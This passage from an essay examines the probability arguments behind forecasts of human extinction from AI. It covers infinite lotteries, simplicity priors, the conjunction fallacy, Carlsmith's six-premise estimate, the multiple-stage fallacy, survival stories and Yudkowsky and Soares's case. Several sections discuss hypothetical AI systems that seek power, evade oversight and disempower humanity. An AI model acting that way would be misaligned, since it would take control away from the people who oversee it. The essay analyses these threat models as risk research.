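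The same thing happens with a long enough finite description. Any particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹, yet anyone who tosses a coin a hundred times gets one of these sequences. Whole histories of the universe are an extreme case, since many candidate systems of physical laws give the actual one a chance of zero. Elga (2003) calls this the zero-fit problem in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*. It is awkward for philosophers who want to judge a system of laws partly by how probable it makes what really happened. Elga proposes asking instead whether the actual world is typical of the worlds a theory describes.

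Every specific future has a probability near zero, including the one that will happen. If that counted against extinction, it would count just as much against every future in which humanity survives.

### De Finetti's infinite lottery

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the most serious case for allowing equal weights on an infinite list. He imagined a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number, and he thought a person with no information about the draw should be allowed to consider every ticket equally likely to win. Countable additivity rules this out because it requires that person to give nearly all the probability to some finite set of tickets, even with no reason to prefer them. De Finetti thought it strange that a purely formal axiom should have this effect.

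De Finetti also wanted a proof of countable additivity. According to *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012), he rejected adopting it by convention and denied that it follows from observed frequencies. If a machine prints 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, for example, the frequencies of the numbers printed so far always add up to 1, but the frequency of each number shrinks towards zero.

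His solution was to require only *finite additivity*, which lets us add the probabilities of any finite number of mutually exclusive events. Each ticket then gets a probability of zero, as does any finite set of tickets, while the probability that some ticket wins is still 1. These values are consistent because finite additivity doesn't apply to sums over infinitely many tickets.

Critics have replied that no machine could run such a lottery, since any real process would favour numbers near the start of the list. Bartha answers that this objection concerns physical chances rather than credences. Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. They should have a credence of 1/2 that the chosen coin will land heads, even though they know neither coin is fair.

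A more damaging criticism is that a person who gives every ticket a probability of zero should accept bets that guarantee a loss. They should be willing to promise to pay a dollar if ticket 7 wins, asking nothing in return. If they make this promise about every ticket, they are certain to lose a dollar. No finite number of these promises guarantees a loss, and de Finetti replied that the criticism assumes infinitely many fair bets are fair when taken together, which is the kind of step he rejected.

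The mathematician Lester Dubins found a problem that does not involve betting. Suppose someone is about to announce a whole number. Either they drew it from de Finetti's lottery, or they tossed a fair coin and counted the tosses up to the first head. You give each explanation a probability of 1/2. Whatever number n you hear, Bayes' rule gives

P(lottery | n) = (½ × 0) / (½ × 0 + ½ × 1/2ⁿ) = 0

You therefore know in advance that hearing the number will make you certain it didn't come from the lottery, yet you now think there is an even chance that it did. De Finetti said that such results seem paradoxical only until we get used to them. Howson (2014) agreed, arguing in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* that Dubins's case only looks like a paradox, but in *Beyond finite additivity*, published after his death, he calls it a real inconsistency. To avoid it, he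 proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity. Under this rule, if each claim on a countably infinite list has a probability of 1, then so does the claim that they are all true. This rules out the lottery, in which "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have a probability of 1 although one ticket must win.

Dubins's case is also a problem for anyone who uses the lottery to model the future. If they give any credence to a rival view on which every numbered future has a positive probability, then learning which future happened would always convince them that the futures had not been equally likely.

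Giving up countable additivity also affects ordinary science, because scientists routinely use laws of large numbers and a theory of integration that depend on it (*Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, 2021). But *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (DiBella, 2022) shows that a version of the standard argument against the infinite lottery would also rule out weighting the moments in an hour equally, which hardly anyone wants to abandon.

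### Infinite classes in the lottery

Suppose we accept all these drawbacks. In the lottery, any single future has probability zero, and so does any finite set of futures. But if survival can happen in endlessly many ways, so can extinction, because the date and other details can vary without limit in both. We therefore need to know what probability an infinite set of futures has in the lottery.

Some sets have a natural probability. The share of even numbers among the first n numbers approaches 1/2 as n grows, so the even numbers should get 1/2. Mathematicians call this limiting share the set's *natural density*. Some sets don't have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits, which make up about 10% of the numbers up to 10,000, about 90% of those up to 100,000, about 10% of those up to a million, and so on without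 settling down. Finitely additive probabilities that match every natural density can still assign this set different values. Kerkvliet and Meester propose a stricter definition of uniformity that fixes more of these values and gives this set 1/2, but using it requires accepting their extra conditions.

Even the word "uniform" has several meanings here. *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (Lei and Kadane, 2018) compares how three of them affect the chance that two random whole numbers have no common factor larger than 1. If uniform means that probabilities must match limiting shares, the chance is 6/π², or about 61%. If it means only that moving every number one place along changes no probabilities, or only that all remainders are equally likely when dividing by any given number, the chance can be anything from 0 to 61%.

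The difficulty is worse for futures because, unlike whole numbers, they have no standard order. Suppose there are infinitely many deadly futures and infinitely many harmless ones, which we can put in a list. If we alternate between the two kinds, half the entries are deadly. If we list 99 harmless futures after each deadly one, the share falls to 1%. Both lists contain every future exactly once. In *Infinite Lottery Machines*, Norton quotes Jaynes, who said the probability that a whole number is even "can have any answer we please", depending on how one approaches the infinite set. Jaynes concluded that probability theory should admit only infinite sets with a specified limiting process. Norton objects that cosmologists actually face this problem, because some theories imply infinitely many "pocket universes" with no preferred order.

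Bartha and Norton respond to the reordering problem in opposite ways, but neither response makes extinction unlikely. Bartha accepts that the order matters. He also suggests calling any two tickets equally likely without giving either a probability, since any positive number is too large and zero is too small. On this view, equal weighting doesn't even show that any one future is improbable. Norton thinks a lottery that favours some orders over others isn't choosing without favour, so he gives up finite additivity as well. He gives the same chance to every infinite set that leaves out infinitely many tickets. Applied to futures, this makes "humanity dies out" and "humanity survives" equally well supported, much as his account of complete ignorance did.

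### Equal weights over years

The natural way to order possible extinctions is by date. Equal weights for all future years would make the probability of extinction zero within the next century, and also within the next billion years. Countable additivity rules these weights out. If extinction has a positive probability of ever happening, then 99% of that probability must fall within some finite number of years, though the axiom doesn't determine whether that number is a hundred or a trillion.

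Bartha discusses a similar case, in which a sceptic receives an endless stream of reports, all 1 so far, and wonders when the first 0 will come. The philosopher Kevin Kelly had complained that countable additivity makes us expect early counterexamples for no good reason. Bartha answers that the possible times for the first 0 aren't symmetrical, because it can be report 50 only if the previous 49 reports were 1s.

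In the same way, giving every year the same risk of extinction makes later dates less likely, because extinction in year 50 requires humanity to survive the first 49 years. If each year carries a 1% risk, provided humanity has survived until then, the probability of extinction is 1% in year 1, 0.99% in year 2 and about 0.61% in year 50.

### Infinitesimals and the ban on zero

Some philosophers favor *regularity*, the principle that a rational person should have a credence above zero in every claim that is possible as far as they know. Statisticians call similar advice Cromwell's rule. This is sensible for extinction, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a credence of zero. But the principle excludes only 0 and 1, so it allows both one in a trillion and 90%.

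Ordinary numbers can't give every exact moment in an hour a positive probability, as regularity requires. At most n moments can have a probability of 1/n or more, so we could list all the moments with a positive probability by going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An hour contains too many moments to list, so nearly all of them would have probability zero. *Regularity and Infinitesimal Credences* describes how regularity led David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and others to allow *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

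Infinitesimals also allow a version of de Finetti's lottery in which every ticket has a positive chance. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) constructs one, and Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016) argue in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* that such probabilities can satisfy regularity and still add up over infinite sets, under a different rule for infinite sums. *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers* (2026) assigns the whole set of tickets an infinite size ω, so each ticket has a probability of 1/ω and the even numbers have 1/2. The odd numbers from 3 upwards have 1/2 − 1/ω, slightly less than all the odd numbers, whereas natural density gives both sets 1/2.

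Pruss (2013) proves in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* that even infinitesimals can't preserve regularity if the set of possibilities is large enough. In *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, Parker defends another kind of argument, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson made with coins. An endless run of heads starting from the first toss is like one starting from the second in every relevant way, so the two should be equally likely. But the first run also needs a head on the first toss, so its probability is half that of the second. Both conditions hold only if the two probabilities are zero.

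The objection hardly depends on who is right, because an infinite class of futures can have a probability of 1/2 even if each exact future has an infinitesimal probability.

### Weighting by simplicity

If the weights on an infinite list must be unequal, we need some way to choose them. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The descriptions are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each binary digit, or bit. A program of L bits therefore has a weight of 1/2ᴸ, and each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 30-bit program gets about one in a billion. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends this weighting because it combines two old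 maxims, keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence and preferring the simpler ones.

Such a prior has a mathematical advantage. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a forecaster who averages the predictions of many hypotheses, each with a weight w. The forecaster gives whatever happens at least w times the probability that a hypothesis with weight w gave it. If we measure loss as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability given to what happened, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most −log₂ w bits. For a 30-bit program, which has weight 2⁻³⁰, the limit is 30 bits, however long the forecasting goes on.

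But as Sterkenburg points out, this guarantee comes from giving every hypothesis some positive weight, and favoring simpler hypotheses adds nothing to it. No one can carry out the ideal method exactly, either, because for any forecasting program, we can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next digit that the program gave a probability of 1/2 or less.

The main objection to Solomonoff's prior is that the length of a description depends on the language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares two universal machines. On the "natural" one, an endless string of zeros has a shorter program than a string that starts with zeros and then switches to ones, while on the "gruesome" one it has a longer program. After a run of zeros, the natural machine's prior gives a higher probability to another zero, but the gruesome machine's prior may give a higher probability to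 a one. Any two universal machines can simulate each other with a translation program of fixed length, but there is no limit on how long that program can be for different pairs of machines. As Sterkenburg notes, the ratio between the probabilities two machines give a particular sequence "can be literally anything". *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, that any way of acting in any environment is optimal under the prior of some universal machine.

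Defenders reply that the differences between machines disappear as data accumulate. That helps with long sequences of similar events, such as daily weather, but much less with human extinction, which can happen only once and would leave no forecasters to correct their priors.

A simplicity prior does not make doom more likely just because, as Cowen remarks, a story of doom can end with "boom!" Solomonoff's weights apply to programs that reproduce everything observed so far, and "boom!" reproduces none of it. A fair comparison would need one complete program that leads to extinction and another that leads to survival, and the difference in their lengths would still depend on the machine that runs them.

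## From one scenario to the whole class of catastrophes

We can compare some futures without first deciding how to weight them all. If one story contains everything in another story plus an extra detail, it can't be the more probable of the two, whatever prior anyone starts from. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every outcome in which both are true is also an outcome in which A is true. The losses mount quickly. A story with ten details, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. So Cowen is right that specific scenarios are unlikely, even when every step in them is a good bet.

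A story also deserves little credence if no evidence favors it over its rivals. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, named this mistake in *Privileging the Hypothesis*. He imagines a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass. Snodgrass could have done it, but so could anyone else in town. If the killer lives there, the chance that it was Snodgrass starts at one in a million. To raise it to about even, the police would need evidence about a million times more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent. The detective has skipped most of the work of solving the case, which is narrowing a million suspects to a handful.

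People who predict catastrophe can make the same mistake. Someone who describes an AI that orders an engineered virus from a particular laboratory in 2031, and then asks why this couldn't happen, has named a Snodgrass. Such a disaster would be large enough to justify looking for evidence, but its size doesn't make it more likely.

Extinction as a whole can be far more likely than any one scenario that leads to it. Suppose someone in a city of a million people commits a murder. Before any clues turn up, each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of being the killer. But about a tenth of people are left-handed, so the police can put the probability that the killer is left-handed at about 10% without naming a suspect.

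### How detail makes a story convincing

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that most people break the rule about added detail when the detail fits the story. They described Linda to 142 undergraduates as a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

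Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To rule this out, the researchers reworded the option as a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. When another 60 students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

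Expert knowledge of the subject didn't prevent this error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the unusual symptom and a typical one together as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked, 60 said they had taken a listed symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

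The experiments closest to forecasts of catastrophe took place in 1982. In April, 245 students estimated the probability of several events in the following year. In July, so did 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome together with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means:

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
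|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries break off relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

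In the Polish case, respondents gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one. As Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, the people who answered the short question could not have read it as "a break in relations without an invasion", because they never saw the longer one.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than to judge the chance that both occur, and the higher first figure raises their estimate of the second. Another of their experiments supports this. They asked 115 students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man being over 55, so that age could not explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%.

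Another possible explanation is that the forecasters who got the short question didn't think of Poland, while the longer question gave the others that idea. In that case, at least part of the error is that 0.14% was too low for a break in relations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that the two averages are inconsistent. So it doesn't simply support people who think forecasts of doom are too high. A vivid story can make one scenario seem too likely, but people can also underestimate a broad class of events when they can't think of many ways it could happen.

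Tversky and Kahneman saw a similar danger in planning with scenarios. They thought the method favours outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

### Ten routes to extinction

Extinction can come about in many unlikely ways. Its probability is at least that of the likeliest route and at most the sum over all the routes, and where it falls between the two depends on how the routes are related. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a probability of 5%:

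| How the routes are related | Calculation | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10 × 5% | 50% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |
| All depend on a global collapse that has a 10% chance; each then has a separate 50% chance | 10% × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) | 10% |
| They always happen together | 5% | 5% |

The answer depends partly on what a 5% chance for asteroids means. If it is the probability that an asteroid actually ends humanity, the total is 50%, because humanity can die out only once and the outcomes exclude one another. If it is the probability that an asteroid would kill everyone had nothing else done so first, the total is 40% when the ten dangers are unrelated. Shared causes lower that total further, because the catastrophes then tend to occur in the same futures. For example, a breakdown in cooperation between governments could make war, pandemics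 and reckless AI development all more likely.

None of this makes extinction likely. Ten routes at 0.05% each add up to at most 0.5%, and there are also endless routes to survival. But because small probabilities can add up, the improbability of one story about extinction doesn't show that extinction is improbable. Showing that requires figures for all the other stories too.

A long list of routes to catastrophe can inflate the total probability, because most people are reluctant to write down a probability as small as 0.01%. Someone who names sixty ways for humanity to die out, and gives each 1% because that seems suitably small, gets a total of 60%. If the right figure for each were 0.01%, the total would be 0.6%. People seldom write out such a sum. More often they call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that only one of several things has to go wrong, and leave the listener to assume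 that so many dangers must add up to a large one.

### Estimating one route by stages

The 5% for each route has to come from somewhere, and a common method is to divide the route into stages and multiply. For three stages, the formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This holds for any three claims, whether or not they are independent, provided that each probability takes the earlier stages as given.

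The most detailed use of the method for AI is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans based on a good understanding of how power works. His argument for catastrophe by 2070 has six premises:

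| Premise, given the ones above it | His credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
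| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The credences are his own judgements, and he explains what lowers each one. The fourth premise requires that people fail to respond to earlier, smaller accidents. For the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the defeat of the human race.

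The result does not measure extinction risk, since people might survive the kind of existential catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind. He also leaves out catastrophes in which humans use AI to do harm. Even for AI that seeks power, he considers 5% a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false. For instance, somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

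Small changes to the premises' probabilities make a large difference to their product. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities are enough for such an increase, since credences of 80, 85, 50, 75, 45 and 95% would produce 11%, and none of these is more than 15 points above his original.

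Carlsmith himself finds Cowen's objection somewhat persuasive. His picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he has a background sense that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He tried to allow roughly for this in his figures. He also worries about a bias in the other direction, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it. His scenario is still much broader than a story about one company's AI in one year. The premises don't specify who builds the systems, what the systems want or how they gain power, so the 5% covers a great many stories.

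### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates of this kind come out too low, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which implies a probability of no more than about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

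This error is easy to overstate. If we keep Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and use the market's 75% for the last two together, the original forecast rises from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still low. Traders also knew how comfortably Trump had won, while Silver in August could only suppose that he had got through the earlier stages. Even Arbital's page says that a low forecast may have been reasonable at the time. One surprising nomination isn't enough to show whether the method is bad.

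To judge the fifth stage of a six-stage scenario properly, a forecaster must imagine a world in which the first four have happened and revise their other beliefs to fit it. Most people don't revise enough, which can make their estimate for the whole scenario too low. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%, but if the probabilities, each taking the earlier stages as given, are 50, 80, 90, 90, 95 and 95%, the answer is 29%.

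A simple model shows why later figures might rise like this. Suppose that a candidate has a one-in-four chance of being much stronger than he looks. A strong candidate passes each stage with a probability of 95%, and a weak one with a probability of 35%. Before the contest begins, every stage considered separately has a probability of exactly 50%:

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.5

But each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, which raises the chance of passing the next stage. The six conditional probabilities are 50, 64, 78, 87, 92 and 94%, and the chance of passing all six is 18.5%. Multiplying the six unconditional probabilities instead would give about a twelfth of that, even though each one is correct.

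Conditional probabilities can also be lower than unconditional ones. Carlsmith expects harm from badly behaved AI to provoke product recalls, new laws and international agreements, so reaching his fourth stage gives people a strong reason to prevent the fifth. Anyone who routinely corrects staged estimates upwards has to assume that shared causes matter more than such reactions. They probably do in an election campaign, where one candidate's popularity affects every stage, but it is an open question whether they do for AI.

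Arbital's page describes other ways in which the answer can come out too low:

- Some of the stages may be optional. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.
- People tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. Ten stages at 80% give 11%, and twenty give about 1%, so with enough stages almost anything looks impossible.
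- A sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to list more stages.

The multiplication formula is always true, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls this way of estimating probabilities "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should use it. The errors come from the figures people put into the formula and from treating optional stages as necessary. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster who judges the conclusion directly, or uses only two or three premises, can easily overlook how many things have to go right or wrong.

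Jeff Kaufman had a personal reason to defend the method, since Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that his probabilities did take the earlier stages as given, and that he knew of no important alternative to his main path, which was to scan the brain and run it on a computer. For example, he gave the physical revival of a frozen body less than 0.1%. He also denies looking for a low answer, since he had set a threshold beforehand and would have signed up for cryonics if the estimate had passed it. He admits that the earlier stages are hard to imagine vividly enough, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they came to a 75% chance of failure by themselves.

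His best evidence is from business. Companies often want to know what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as seeing an advertisement, visiting a website and buying something. They estimate the share who continue at each step and multiply these shares, and Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the overall share. But a company can measure how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, and nobody has a thousand past civilisations to observe like this. The business evidence therefore supports multiplying the estimates, but does little to show that people can guess the conditional probabilities for a chain of events that has never begun.

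Carlsmith knew of the criticism and tested his estimate against it. He reduced the six premises to three: the systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones cause a catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of what must go well, and estimated a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The agreement only weakly supports his estimate, because he was trying to make his figures consistent and, by his own account, had got used to thinking in six stages. A better test would be to give each version to people who had not seen the others.

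### Listing the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They start from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and they describe four main ways in which this could happen:

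- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer of protection has holes, and disaster requires the holes to line up. If s₁ is the chance that the first layer works, s₂ the chance that the second works given that the first has failed, and so on, then

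P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

If each of four layers has a 50% chance of working, P(doom) is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. To get the risk down to 1%, each of the four would need a 68% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist who wants to rule out any significant risk has to be unreasonably confident in these stories.

A figure of 68% seems less reasonable once one considers what it takes as given. Oversight matters only if science has put no limit on AI, attempts at a ban have failed and some of the resulting systems have the goal of destroying humanity. People would then have to catch and disable every one of those systems before it achieved that goal. The layers may also fail for the same reason. A race between countries could prevent a ban and leave developers little time for work on alignment or oversight. Someone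 who gives the four layers a 50, 40, 30 and 20% chance of success gets a P(doom) of 17%.

This can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and their "doom" includes a drastic fall in population and a world in which AI leaves humans unable to make meaningful choices. Over such a period, a temporary shortage of data or a fifty-year ban would hardly matter. In their replies to critics, they add that over thousands of years even nation states pose serious risks of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. A sizeable probability for AI over so long a period therefore doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous unless it is compared with the probabilities for other dangers.

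They see shifting the burden of proof to sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive, as an advantage of their approach. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes this as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could save it. Starting there can reveal neglected assumptions, but it can't make doom more probable. It could also make an estimate of the probability of doom too high if the list of survival stories is incomplete. For instance, AI systems might hold one another in check or find it useful to trade with humans, and neither possibility fits neatly under the four headings.

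Both possibilities do appear on a list by the political commentator Richard Hanania, who uses much the same structure to argue for optimism. People who expect doom, Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argues, have to be right about everything, while a sceptic needs only one good objection. Ten objections with a 20% chance each would leave the worriers with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. He then gives eight objections with figures that he cheerfully says he made up:

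| Objection | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns | 25% |
| Alignment turns out to be fairly easy | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if somebody programs it to | 25% |
| AI is simply benevolent | 10% |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with humans | 10% |
| AI systems keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| "Intelligence" is not a single thing that AI can have more of | 35% |

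Multiplying the chances that each is wrong gives 12%. Hanania then allows a 40% chance that nobody could prevent the disaster even in theory, and another 40% chance that politics would get in the way, which leaves 4%. This is the probability of a danger that people can do something about, so it indicates how useful the work might be. The probability of the danger itself remains 12%. He considers even 4% high enough to justify working on the problem.

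The 12% depends on treating the objections as independent, and Hanania sees that they aren't. He says the third is arguably part of the second and the first is close to the last. If we drop the third and merge the first into the last, the answer rises from 12% to 22%. The eight probabilities add up to 180%, so some of the objections must overlap. Depending on how much they overlap, the chance that every objection fails could be anywhere from zero to 65%. It is 65% if the overlap is as large as possible, so that the other objections are true only when the likeliest one is.

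Hanania also thinks that dividing the objections further would make the case for doom look weaker, because one could list many ways of solving alignment and give each a probability. But, as with the harmless starship scenarios, listing them doesn't increase the 30% he has already given to easy alignment, unless it reminds him of something he had left out.

The rule that one good objection is enough also may not hold. Hanania grants that AI systems checking one another could be dangerous for humans as well as helpful, so that objection could be true and humanity could still die out. This possibility would make his estimate too low. It would be too high if all eight objections were wrong but something else saved humanity. He mentions only the second possibility, and says that objections he hasn't thought of would lower the number.

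Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues, and Hanania reach different conclusions, but they all multiply the chances that the various ways of avoiding catastrophe fail. Carlsmith's 65% chance that powerful AI arrives, for example, leaves a 35% chance of something like a technical plateau, which is also Hanania's figure for stagnation. They differ in how many ways of avoiding catastrophe they list, what time period and harm they consider, and whether they take the earlier items into account when judging each one.

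The number of items alone can have a large effect. Suppose that someone with no idea about any of these questions writes 50% beside every line:

| List | What catastrophe requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | All are true | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories | All fail | 6.3% |
| Hanania's eight objections | All are wrong | 0.4% |
| Ten independent routes to extinction | At least one happens | 99.9% |

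As with the starship lists, the differences come entirely from how the lists were written. Real estimates draw on some knowledge, but the same effect partly distorts them whenever people are unsure of an item and choose a figure near the middle. One check is to have different people estimate catastrophe and survival from separate lists and see whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. When someone lists too many mutually exclusive routes, the probabilities sometimes add up to more than 100%, which reveals the mistake. Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives no such warning, because each added stage only moves the product closer to zero, and a sceptic already expects a very small number.

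## Counting arguments that catastrophe is likely

Some people who expect AI to kill everyone also reason by counting, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that an advanced AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, and hardly any of those goals require living humans. Extinction is therefore likely unless somebody manages to pick one of the rare safe goals. A broader version of the argument is that almost none of the countless ways to arrange the atoms on the Earth's surface include a living person, so a machine powerful enough to rearrange those atoms will probably leave nobody alive.

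These arguments have the same gap as the objection they oppose, because safe goals can be a small share of the possible goals and still be the likely result. The probabilities assigned to those goals need some basis, which could be a symmetry (as with dice), a law of physics, or the process that trains the AI.

### Arrangements of atoms

We can test the version about atoms against the past. Yesterday, too, arrangements with eight billion living people were a vanishingly small share of all possible arrangements, so weighting every arrangement equally would have given humanity almost no chance of lasting until today. Humanity lasted because each day's arrangement develops from the previous day's, and people eat, heal and have children.

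In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to a common creationist argument. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds possible at each position, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and only a tiny fraction of them do anything useful. Creationists conclude that evolution could never have found the useful ones. They are right that a random draw would fail, but natural selection keeps whatever works slightly better and builds on it.

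Yudkowsky defended a related way of thinking in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). He uses "antiprediction" for a claim that sounds bold and specific but only rules out a narrow range of possibilities. "Aliens won't have a sense of humour" sounds specific because humans assume that every mind has one, but it only rules out the small part of the space of possible minds that has humour. The idea is a good warning against expecting aliens or AIs to resemble us, but it is hard to turn into a probability.

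Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that goes from below human intelligence to far above it in less than a week. A week is 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals (the Planck time is a natural unit far shorter than anything physicists can measure), and he points out that human timescales are nothing special on an exponential scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe. If we spread probability evenly over that scale, the probability that the change takes less than a week is about 81%. If we spread it evenly over ordinary time, from zero to 13.8 billion years, the probability is about one in 700 billion. As with edges and volumes in the cube factory, the answer depends on the choice of scale.

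### Predicting the end without the path

The best-known recent case for expecting extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They don't claim to know how anyone will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or how it would kill people. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the book treats such questions as "hard calls", because small changes in circumstances could change the answers. "Easy calls" are predictions about where a process ends up. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Similarly, nobody can predict the moves of a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but Stockfish will win. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary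 of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's easy call about AI is that people who build a superhuman system will, by default, lose control of it.

They are right that an endpoint can be predictable when the path isn't. This is a good answer to Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are unlikely, because every particular game against Stockfish is also extremely unlikely, yet Stockfish's win is predictable. But the reason the endpoint is predictable matters, and it differs between the two examples.

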